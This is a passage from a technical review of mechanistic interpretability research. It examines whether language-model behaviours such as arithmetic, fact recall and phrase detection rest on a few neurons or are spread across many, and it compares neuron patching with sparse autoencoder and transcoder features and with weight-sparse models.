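*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" It finds that the model first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. Moving the internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" into the question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Moving it from the months question into "6+8=" often produced "14".

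To find where this happens, they trained a small subspace of the residual stream so that swapping its contents between two prompts would swap the sum. The sum appears at the last token after the MLP layer numbered 18, out of 32. They then looked for neurons in that layer whose output vectors point largely into the subspace. If R is the projection onto the subspace and d_i is the output vector of neuron i, the score is

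ω_i = |R d_i| / |d_i|

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only to the subspace. For addition, only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. The same procedure gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one neuron for hours were among the 28 for addition.

The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent. For the calendar and clock questions, it covers steps of up to one full cycle.

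| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The two middle columns are convincing together. The model fails most sums without the 28 neurons, but it still gets most of them right when the layer's other 14,308 neurons are set to zero. These ablations act on ordinary neurons and don't depend on a trained subspace, which can give misleading results, as the earlier example of an inactive pathway showed. However, they cover only one layer and leave the rest of the model intact. When only the 28 remained, most of the extra mistakes came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that help with those sums.

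Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, a period of 10 tracks the last digit, and a period of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even. Each period T is like a clock face with T marks. Each neuron with that period adds a small arrow, and the arrows' total points to the correct mark.

Gated neurons are well suited to this because they multiply two readings of their input. With x = 2πa/T and y = 2πb/T for two numbers a and b, the position of their sum on the clock follows from

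cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar formula for the sine. An ideal multiplier would need four products for each period, or about two dozen for six periods. The real neurons are less tidy, but on the hours task 17 of the 28 do read mainly one of the two numbers through the gate and mainly the other through the second matrix.

Even here, testing one neuron at a time would be less informative. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed both neurons with a period of 2, the model could still compute the sum, but it gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

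The effect also depends on how the question is worded. On one rephrased weekday question, zeroing the 28 neurons cut accuracy from 95.2 to 50.0 per cent, much as before. On a rephrased question about the time of a flight, the intact model got only 39.5 per cent right. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered this to 23.0 per cent, and keeping only those 28 lowered it to 20.3 per cent, so the model also needed other neurons in the layer for that wording.

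*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic neurons as a "bag of heuristics", each following simple numerical rules. Neuron 3168 in layer 30, for example, promotes "5", "05" and "005", and one of its rules covers results from 4 to 6. Such a coarse rule can't pick out an answer alone, so the model has to combine several.

### A wrong sum as an exception

Unlike addition, most facts don't follow a rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) combined rule-learning and memorisation by training a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers for 5 per cent of them. The model first learned to add, and gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums. It memorised the wrong answers only later, and still added new sums correctly.

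This let the researchers patch between two stages of the same model. For each neuron, they replaced its activation in the final model with its activation on the same sum before memorisation, and measured how much this weakened the memorised answer. The patch makes sense only if the neuron kept its role between the two stages, and the activation patterns did stay largely the same.

One memorised error was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true sum is 7564. The neuron with the most influence on it was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On this sum, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Other sums in the same range still activated it strongly. Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic", meaning that the neuron still follows its general rule except on one input.

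Du and colleagues describe the storage as distributed. They identify the most influential neuron but don't establish how much of the effect it carries, so their result isn't evidence that one neuron stores the error. Patching whole layers back to their earlier activations sharply weakened the memorised errors and hardly affected ordinary addition, so the errors lie in the MLP layers, mainly the upper ones. To store about 2,000 errors, the model altered neurons that it already used for other sums, so a neuron that is important for one error may be unimportant for another.

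### What the compact cases share

The model uses the same 28 addition neurons for 10,000 pairs of numbers and for months, weekdays and hours. These neurons represent a few properties of the sum, which the model needs for every one of these prompts. The other strong single neurons also have general roles. Pythia's baseball neuron responds to a whole category of athletes, whereas a neuron for just one athlete would be inactive on almost all text. L23/N8079 in Llama helps choose between a capital and its state.

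*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports the link with frequent use. It found that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. It also searched for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. If names behave like these phrases, the failure to find a Michael Jordan neuron is to be expected.

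Depth seems to matter too. In Gemma 3 4B, features that match a neuron account for almost none of the feature activations in early layers but over half from the middle of the model onwards. The addition neurons are just past the middle of Llama, and the greater-than neurons are near the end of GPT-2. But the baseball neuron is in layer 5 of 32, and Balogh's search of GPT-2's last layer found no neurons that stored facts. Depth may matter mainly because models recognise names and phrases in early layers and choose between a few answer types later. No study has compared a common rule with a rare fact in the same layer, which would separate the two explanations.

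### Do the same neurons recur?

Li and Subramani asked whether prompts for the same task use the same units. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- naming the person who receives an object
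- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage
- answering science exam questions from the easy part of a test called ARC
- answering questions from its harder part, ARC Challenge

For each task they took 1,000 prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. They scored every unit on every prompt, once with integrated gradients and once with RelP, and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. They did this separately for MLP neurons and for components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP layers.

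If C_i is the circuit for prompt i, and S_P is the set of units that appear in at least P per cent of the circuits, their measure is

Reuse@P = average over all prompts of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where the bars count units. If a circuit has 100 neurons and four of them appear in at least half of all the circuits for the task, its reuse at P = 50 is 4 per cent.

| Units | Integrated gradients | RelP |
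|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6 | 78.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9 | 4.5 |

These percentages are medians across models and tasks at P = 50. Neuron reuse fell below 2 per cent at P = 75 and almost to zero at P = 85.

The contrast is real, but both ends of it are somewhat exaggerated. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and a component circuit contains 24 units, at least 20 of which are MLP layers on average. Any two sets of 20 layers chosen from those 26 share at least 14, so this model's high overlap is weak evidence about how it solves a task.

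For neurons, the threshold can miss a lot of overlap. Suppose each prompt's circuit were a random 40 per cent of the neurons in the same quarter of the model. Each neuron in that quarter would appear in about 40 per cent of the circuits, and any two circuits would share about 40 per cent of their neurons on average. But no neuron would reach the 50 per cent threshold, so reuse would be zero. A reuse figure of 3.9 per cent therefore doesn't mean that two prompts share only 3.9 per cent of their neurons.

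### The shared neurons still matter

Li and Subramani then set the shared neurons to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Averaged over all tasks and models, zeroing the shared neurons reduced accuracy more than the control did, by about half of the original accuracy. The result was similar for both scoring methods and under mean ablation.

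Removing the shared neurons did not always reduce accuracy. The models were often only slightly better than chance at logical expressions, so removing neurons could not lower their accuracy much. Accuracy also stayed the same on the task of naming the recipient.

Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task than component circuits. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own shared neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. For components, the gap was 0.7 points. With RelP, the gap was 26.8 points for neurons and 5.4 for components. The neuron sets for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the two ARC tasks.

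In Gemma 2 2B, only about 170 of the 239,616 neurons appeared in at least half of the circuits for ARC Challenge, but zeroing them reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. The effect again looks concentrated, though probably in neurons that track where the right option is or which letter to give, rather than in neurons specific to science. The scores favour such neurons because the corrupted prompt for each question contains the same question and options in a different order, which changes the letter of the right answer.

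### Two kinds of spread

An effect can spread over many neurons within one prompt, or over different neurons on different prompts. Either can occur without the other:

| | Same neurons on every prompt | Different neurons on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Few neurons per prompt** | one neuron for odd sums | one neuron for each fact |
| **Many neurons per prompt** | one common feature spread over 400 neurons | each fact spread over its own 400 neurons |

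Averaging over prompts before ranking the neurons makes it impossible to tell whether each prompt depends on many neurons or on a few that change from prompt to prompt. Suppose 100 prompts each depend on a single neuron with an effect of 1, and that neuron is different every time. Each of the 100 neurons then has an average effect of 0.01, so the effective number of neurons is 100 when calculated from the averages, but 1 when calculated separately for each prompt. Hundreds of tiny average effects may therefore be large effects that occur on different prompts.

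Dai and colleagues found some of this variation in BERT, where even two facts with the same relation shared few knowledge neurons.

### Why the neurons might change

The simplest explanation for why some tasks share fewer neurons across prompts is that their prompts vary more. If a model needs different knowledge for different questions, it should use different neurons. The colour questions and the ARC questions both ask for a letter, and both use corrupted prompts that reorder the options, but the colour questions closely resemble one another, while the ARC questions cover many subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, about 6,900 neurons appeared in at least half of the colour circuits, compared with about 170 for ARC Challenge.

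The choice of partner prompt adds further variation. For addition, Li and Subramani paired each sum with another chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B has neurons that respond to odd sums. In about half of the pairs, both sums are odd or both are even, so such a neuron's activation hardly changes and its score is close to zero. The neuron could therefore serve the same function on every prompt and still fall short of the 50 per cent threshold.

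Noisy scores probably also contribute to the low overlap between prompts. Ten per cent of Gemma's neurons is about 24,000, far more than the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for grammar, and the order of so many small scores may be largely accidental. The addition results fit this explanation. When each circuit contained only the top 1 per cent of neurons, or about 2,400, some 350 of them appeared in at least half of the circuits. With circuits ten times as large, the number rose only to about 850. The shared set fell from 15 to 4 per cent of the circuit's size, so the strongest neurons recur much more than the rest. But noise among weak neurons can't explain the ARC Challenge results, where only about 37 neurons were shared even among the top 1 per cent.

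The two scoring methods also differed in which neurons they identified as recurring. Li and Subramani compared the shared sets that the methods gave for the same task, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The result averaged 0.16, which for sets of equal size means that about 28 per cent of the neurons in each set were also in the other. Overlap was again highest for addition, at 0.32 to 0.43.

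Consistent differences between the methods, such as RelP's frozen attention weights, are a more likely cause of this disagreement than random errors alone. Errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt can keep a useful neuron out of the shared set, but they are very unlikely to put a useless one into half of 1,000 circuits. Both methods found low reuse, which is some evidence that reuse is low, but neither list of neurons is reliable without real patching.

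Superposition does not by itself predict that the neurons involved will differ between prompts. If a feature is spread over 400 neurons, the same 400 should be involved whenever the model uses that feature. Different prompts would involve different neurons only if they used different features, and that would also be true of a model with one neuron per feature. Superposition increases the number of neurons involved in each prompt and adds some accidental overlap between prompts.

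### Are features more consistent than neurons?

If neurons vary because each one mixes several features, circuits made of features should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream after each layer, and they describe the result as preliminary. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model and over 90 per cent for components.

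Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 per cent for neurons to 41 per cent for features. Without addition, the averages are about 10 per cent for neurons and 13 per cent for features. This fits the idea that addition prompts share a few features that neurons represent only in combination, while prompts within each of the other tasks depend on different features. The comparison is confounded, because the features describe the residual stream, which contains the finished sum, while the neurons belong to the layers that compute it. Using a dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

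The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits but had about a tenth as many shared units. Part of that reduction comes from the procedure, which scored only features whose activation differed between the two prompts and kept the top 10 per cent of those. The resulting circuits had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, compared with 24,000 neurons.

The task of naming the recipient gives the clearest example of important units changing from prompt to prompt. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, while removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that different features select the name in each prompt. Removing over 1,000 of the highest-scoring features might damage almost any prediction,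 but the contrast shows that recurring units can be the least informative. Keeping only neurons that appear on most prompts could therefore discard those that distinguish one answer from another.

### Reuse during training

Li and Subramani also measured reuse during the training of OLMo-2 1B, which has public checkpoints from its training on about 4 trillion tokens. They used P = 95 and, again, circuits of the top 10 per cent. Reuse peaked at 44 to 67 per cent, depending on the task, within the first 32 billion tokens, and fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. It stayed between 0 and 26 per cent for the rest of the main training run. A final stage of training on selected data raised it to between 30 and 33 per cent for the colour questions but lowered it to 7 per cent for naming the recipient.

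The decline was measured in attention heads and whole MLP layers, and nobody has reported the same measurement for OLMo's neurons, so it doesn't show that the model spreads its computations over more neurons as it learns. The model was also close to chance on addition, the colour questions and both ARC tasks for most of its training. Reuse may therefore have been high early on because the model couldn't yet do the tasks and so processed every prompt the same way.

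## Does the effect become concentrated when the units or the model are made sparser?

Replacing neurons with learned features concentrates some effects, most clearly for facts and rare phrases. In later layers, however, many of the most active features are single neurons, so the replacement helps less there. Training a model to use far fewer connections also gives smaller circuits, but it takes at least 100 times as much computing power.

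Making the units or the model sparser tests the superposition explanation. If the model's real units are directions that each span many neurons, patching along those directions should give a few large effects instead of many small ones. In a model with less superposition, single neurons should matter more.

### How to patch a feature

To patch one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher runs the SAE on both prompts and replaces the feature's strength f_i in one run with its strength f_i′ in the other:

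x′ = x + (f_i′ − f_i) · d_i

Here d_i is the feature's direction. The rest of the activation x, including the SAE's error ε, stays the same. Setting f_i′ to zero ablates the feature. If x is a layer's hidden activation, this changes many neurons at once, like moving along the shared direction of 400 neurons in the earlier invented layer, but here the SAE estimates the direction.

A researcher can instead rebuild the whole activation from the features and insert the result. This removes ε, so the output changes even if every feature keeps its strength. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 3.2 with the full reconstruction and 2.9 with one feature missing from it. The feature's effect is the 0.3 drop from the full reconstruction, but a comparison with the intact model would give 1.1.

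A transcoder imitates an MLP layer's whole computation instead of describing one vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as a wide MLP with weights of its own:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the real layer, and z holds the features' activations. Training minimises

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ z_i

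where the second term pushes most activations to zero. The error is now MLP(x) − TC(x). A researcher can keep it by leaving the real layer in place and adding (z_i′ − z_i) · d_i to its output, where d_i is the feature's column of W_dec. Running the transcoder in place of the layer removes the error.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace connections. If e_j is the row of W_enc for feature j in a later layer, feature i contributes z_i · (d_i · e_j) directly to feature j's input. Only z_i depends on the prompt, so the weights alone are enough to tell which features can drive which others. This is harder with SAEs, because features before and after an MLP layer are connected through its thousands of nonlinear activation functions.

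Training penalises feature activity, so few features are active on any token, and a short list of active features is not evidence of superposition. Such evidence depends on whether those few features account for the effect previously spread over many neurons, and whether the model itself uses them.

### Later years, with features instead of neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They studied the second-to-last MLP layer, where about ten neurons are enough to roughly produce the right pattern. They took the 100 neurons and the 100 transcoder features whose activations varied most over the prompts, set all but the top k of either kind to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones.

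With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and matching them took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop, possibly because it raises all the years about equally. Even the complete transcoder fell short of the real layer, so part of the layer's contribution was in the transcoder's error.

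The three most variable features have clear roles. Each responds to start years in a certain range and favours the years that follow.

Superposition predicts this result, but the test favours the features in two ways. First, zeroing the other neurons removes their average output, while the transcoder keeps its offset b_dec, which can hold the layer's average. Mean ablation would be fairer. Second, the transcoder has many more units than the layer has neurons. Each unit can only scale one fixed pattern of preferences over years, so a larger collection can include a better pattern for each range of start years, even if GPT-2 contains no such units.

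### Facts in Gemma 2

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for facts like those in the knowledge-neuron studies. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They selected the features most active on each fact, and used a recent version of the knowledge-neuron search to choose neurons for comparison. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell when they removed the selected units, as a percentage of its original value.

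| Units removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream features after the MLP layer | 85 | 84 |
| MLP features | 73 | 78 |
| Residual-stream features after attention | 42 | 55 |
| MLP neurons | 45 | 43 |

Chen and colleagues also removed units one after another, starting with the most active. Removing the first residual-stream feature lowered the probability by about 60 per cent, roughly three times as much as removing the first neuron.

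The top row isn't a fair comparison with neurons, because the residual stream also contains what attention and all the earlier layers have written. The MLP features are a closer comparison, and removing them also did much more damage than removing neurons. However, Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero directly, whereas they removed features by rebuilding the activation without them. Some of the damage attributed to features may therefore come from losing the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Comparing each result with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would separate the two effects.

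The neuron figures also depend on the search method. For subject-verb agreement in the same two Gemma models, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits nearly as small as SAE feature circuits once they used the right activations and a better score for selecting neurons. Nobody has repeated that comparison on these facts. The gap between neurons and SAE features here could mean that facts rely on superposition more than grammar does, or only that the search missed better neurons.

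The features were also easier to describe. Chen and colleagues had a language model predict each unit's activations and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real ones. In the smaller Gemma, the average correlation was 0.58 for MLP features and 0.18 for neurons. The most active neurons still scored below 0.4 individually, compared with about 0.7 for the most active features. Comparing only the most active units is fairer to neurons, because a fact may activate 20 or more of them, and the weak ones can lower the average.

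### Features that are single neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons of the layers the transcoders imitate. All their main results concern gated layers.

When a gated neuron is strongly active, its activation is close to g · u, the product of its gate reading g and its other reading u. If w_gate and w_up are the weights behind the two readings, the slope of the activation with respect to the input is

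u · w_gate + g · w_up

When the readings are about equal in size, this lies along w_up + w_gate if u is positive and along w_up − w_gate if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Chance can't explain similarities this high, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

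They checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives results for eight of them at the 0.7 threshold. The last two columns show the percentage of features active on ordinary text that were neuron features, averaged separately over the first and second halves of each model's layers.

| Model | Share of all features, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
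|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7 | 43 | 35 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2 | 10 | 25 |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of the activity, because they fire often. In 11 of the 13 transcoders, they were more common among active features in the second half of the layers than in the first. The exceptions are Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 1.7B. In the Qwen models with 4 billion or more parameters, they were already common in the first half.

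The pattern by depth is clearer among features that matter for a prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which features contributed to the model's next word on up to 200 short prompts. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the contributing features for every transcoder they traced except Llama 3.2 1B's, at about 38 per cent. In the first third, the share was at most 33 per cent, and it usually fell when they kept only the strongest contributors. In Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 25 per cent with 100 features per token to 13 per cent with ten.

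These results limit how much superposition can explain in later layers, because neuron patching can already reach many of the units that a transcoder finds there. Superposition could explain more in early layers, where the most influential features mostly don't match any single neuron.

In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, because it doesn't fire on the neuron's weaker activations. This fits a second test, in which a language model had to decide which of two units a piece of text came from. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features when the language model was shown only the strongest activations, but clearly harder when it was shown weaker ones too. So a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and still be polysemantic over its full range.

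### What are the remaining features?

A feature that matches no single neuron may be a real feature in superposition or an artifact of how the transcoder was trained. If it is real, retraining the transcoder from a different random seed should produce it again.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random initialization. Their TopK transcoders keep the 64 most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. The table gives feature counts in thousands.

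| Size of dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78 per cent of the features that both runs found were neuron features. Most features that were not neuron features appeared in only one run. Making the dictionary about 30 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of features found by both runs. That number should have grown much more if the layer had far more features than the smallest dictionary could hold, and each run might therefore have found a different selection.

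The result is weaker for another common design, JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Two JumpReLU runs with about 262,000 features had about 67,000 in common, but only about 13,000 features matched a neuron. So tens of thousands of features were stable across runs without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the best candidates in this experiment for features in superposition.

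The random initialization also influenced what the TopK transcoders learned. Features that matched no neuron kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their initial input direction, while neuron features kept almost none. When training started from the neurons' own directions, the share of features with an input similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same accuracy sooner. Transcoders can therefore be equally accurate with different input directions, so any count of neuron features depends partly on the training method.

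Another check compared how the features and the real layer respond to changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes describing how each output changes with each input. For one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. The Jacobian describes only the response to tiny input changes, though, and a patch can be a large change.

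A layer's most active neurons, with a linear correction, can also replace the full layer while preserving most of the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and added a trained linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting models' predictions were closer to the original models' than those of models with transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. But the researchers had optimised the correction partly for the model's predictions, which gave it an advantage over the transcoders.

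### Addition: more features than neurons

For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that write to a small subspace holding the sum. Using the same threshold, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to this subspace and found 48, 50 and 87. This is a counterexample to the idea that superposition explains the spread everywhere, because the behaviour should then need fewer features than neurons.

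They tested the 87 by subtracting each feature's contribution from the real layer's output, which leaves the transcoder's error in place.

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 |
| All 87 features | 30.6 |
| The 63 features whose output closely matches a neuron's | 75.2 |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6 |

The features respond to sums much as the neurons do, with the same periods. Here the transcoder splits an already compact mechanism into more pieces, and removing all those pieces does slightly less damage than removing the neurons.

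Removing the 24 poorly matched features along with the other 63 lowers accuracy by 63.7 points, while removing the 63 alone lowers it by only 19.1. The 24 therefore contribute, at least once the others are gone, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as side effects of training. The 24 features may partly duplicate the 63, or removing the 63 may leave the right answer only slightly ahead, so that a small further loss changes the model's answer. Measuring logit differences for the same sets would help distinguish these explanations.

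Features and neurons matched similarly in another task, writing text in lines of fixed width, where the model has to track how far along the line it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the eight clearest features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B that peak at a particular position in the line, and seven of them each rose and fell with a single neuron.

### Two-word phrases and the colour red

The clearest evidence for superposition comes from phrases such as "social security" and "public health". In the earlier comparison of 1,500 phrases, transcoder features often singled out a phrase and neurons almost never did. The probes showed that the model can still represent these phrases with small groups of neurons, much as it did with the three neurons for "social security" in Pythia. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, even the best single neuron was unreliable, separating a phrase from similar word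 pairs with an average ROC AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Combining eight neurons raised this to between 0.98 and 0.99.

What a transcoder feature responds to most strongly depends on the transcoder's training method. In Qwen 3 4B, the best feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 21.7 per cent of cases with one method and 2.6 per cent with another, although both transcoders separated the phrases about equally well. A transcoder can therefore detect a phrase without having a feature dedicated to it. The probes also don't show that the model uses the phrase, because nobody ablated these features or neurons.

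The colour red is a counterexample from a later layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active:

- N5039 responds to "red", but also to "transparent" and "visible".
- N7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- N10102 responds to "red" and to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy".

None of them represents red alone. One of the transcoders did have features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The output direction of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

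0.68 × N5039 + 0.38 × N7405 + 0.15 × N10100 + 0.09 × N4137

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for N5039 alone. For a second such feature, four neurons give 0.78 and the best single neuron gives 0.58.

Although this looks like superposition, one neuron supplies most of the direction and a few others refine it. Patching neurons one at a time would probably still find N5039. The example comes from one prompt, and a different transcoder for the same model contained no separate feature for red in the part that mattered for the prediction. Still, the example shows that evidence for superposition in a layer doesn't by itself explain hundreds of tiny effects.

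### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders both look for structure in activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights instead, as Christensen and Smith did for GPT-2 small. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces plus a small remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads from direction v_c and writes to direction u_c. There may be more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the output unchanged, and training searches for combinations that change it. This prevents the method from discarding two pieces just because their effects cancel, since removing only one of them would change the output even though removing both would not.

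They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did, and single mechanisms were split into several units less often. If such pieces are the model's real units, an MLP neuron is only a place where several of them overlap, and its patching effect mixes their contributions. So far, this evidence comes from a very small model.

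### Making the neurons compete

The other approach is to reduce superposition in the model itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the GELU curve with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with much more weight on the largest. In a layer of eight neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the rest keeps 89 per cent of its size when multiplied by its weight. If four neurons each receive an input of 2 and the rest receive 0, the input vector has the same length, but each nonzero input keeps only 22 per cent of its size. The function therefore shrinks features spread over several neurons more than features concentrated in one.

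In blinded tests, people could readily understand a larger share of the neurons in SoLU models, and the models performed about as well as before. But the models also normalise the activations after SoLU, rescaling them to a standard size. If no single neuron dominates, this can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU had made small, so part of the superposition can return. Anthropic's summary of *Softmax Linear Units* says that the change may make some features clearer by "hiding" others. The paper describes the hidden features as probably essential to the model's performance. *Interpretability isn't free*, an essay on the result, interprets this as a sign of a problem that no method can remove.

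If so, superposition is useful to the model, and changing the activation function can move it without eliminating it. But the result is only weak evidence about patching, because a neuron can be easy for people to describe without having a large effect on any answer.

### Models with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested circuit size directly in transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a feature with hundreds of others. They also limited most activations to a quarter of the units at a time.

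They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that set as many units as possible to their average activation while keeping the loss at or below a target. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

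Gao and colleagues measured size by the number of nonzero weights between the units that remained, so a 16-fold reduction doesn't mean 16 times fewer neurons. In a dense model, 100 neurons that read from 100 residual-stream coordinates have 10,000 such weights. If only one weight in 16 were nonzero, the same neurons would have 625. Some of the reduction may therefore come directly from setting weights to zero, even if just as many neurons take part.

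The individual circuits are better evidence that single neurons can matter. The circuit for quotation marks uses nine connections and 12 units, two of which are neurons in the first MLP layer. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention head later copies this signal to the end of the string. Setting every unit outside such a circuit to its average activation leaves performance almost intact, while removing the circuit's own units severely damages it.

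Quotation marks are extremely common in code, though, so this result resembles the compact circuits for grammar and addition in ordinary models. None of the 20 tasks requires recalling a rare fact, such as an athlete's sport. On the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition over a few units may be useful, or that a wider model would remove it.

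Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding more neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. One would expect this if dense models spread features because they have too few neurons. But some of the extra computation comes from hardware designed for dense matrices and from training methods that leave many neurons unused, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains from superposition.

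The circuits may also shrink for another reason. Newgas's small networks spread their computations over many neurons even when they had enough neurons to avoid it, and limiting the number of weights would discourage that kind of spread too. A more compact circuit after sparse training therefore shows that the model didn't need the spread for that task, but it doesn't show that superposition caused the spread.

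Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. One residual-stream coordinate in the sparse model recorded the type of quotation mark. They mapped a change in this coordinate to a direction in the dense model, and moving along that direction made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A single unit in one model can therefore correspond to a direction across many coordinates in another, although a direction that controls an answer isn't always one the model normally uses.

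A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models, including Pythia-70M. This extends the result from selected circuits to weights in general, but it concerns how easy the weights are to explain, not how large their effects are.

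### More neurons, few of them active

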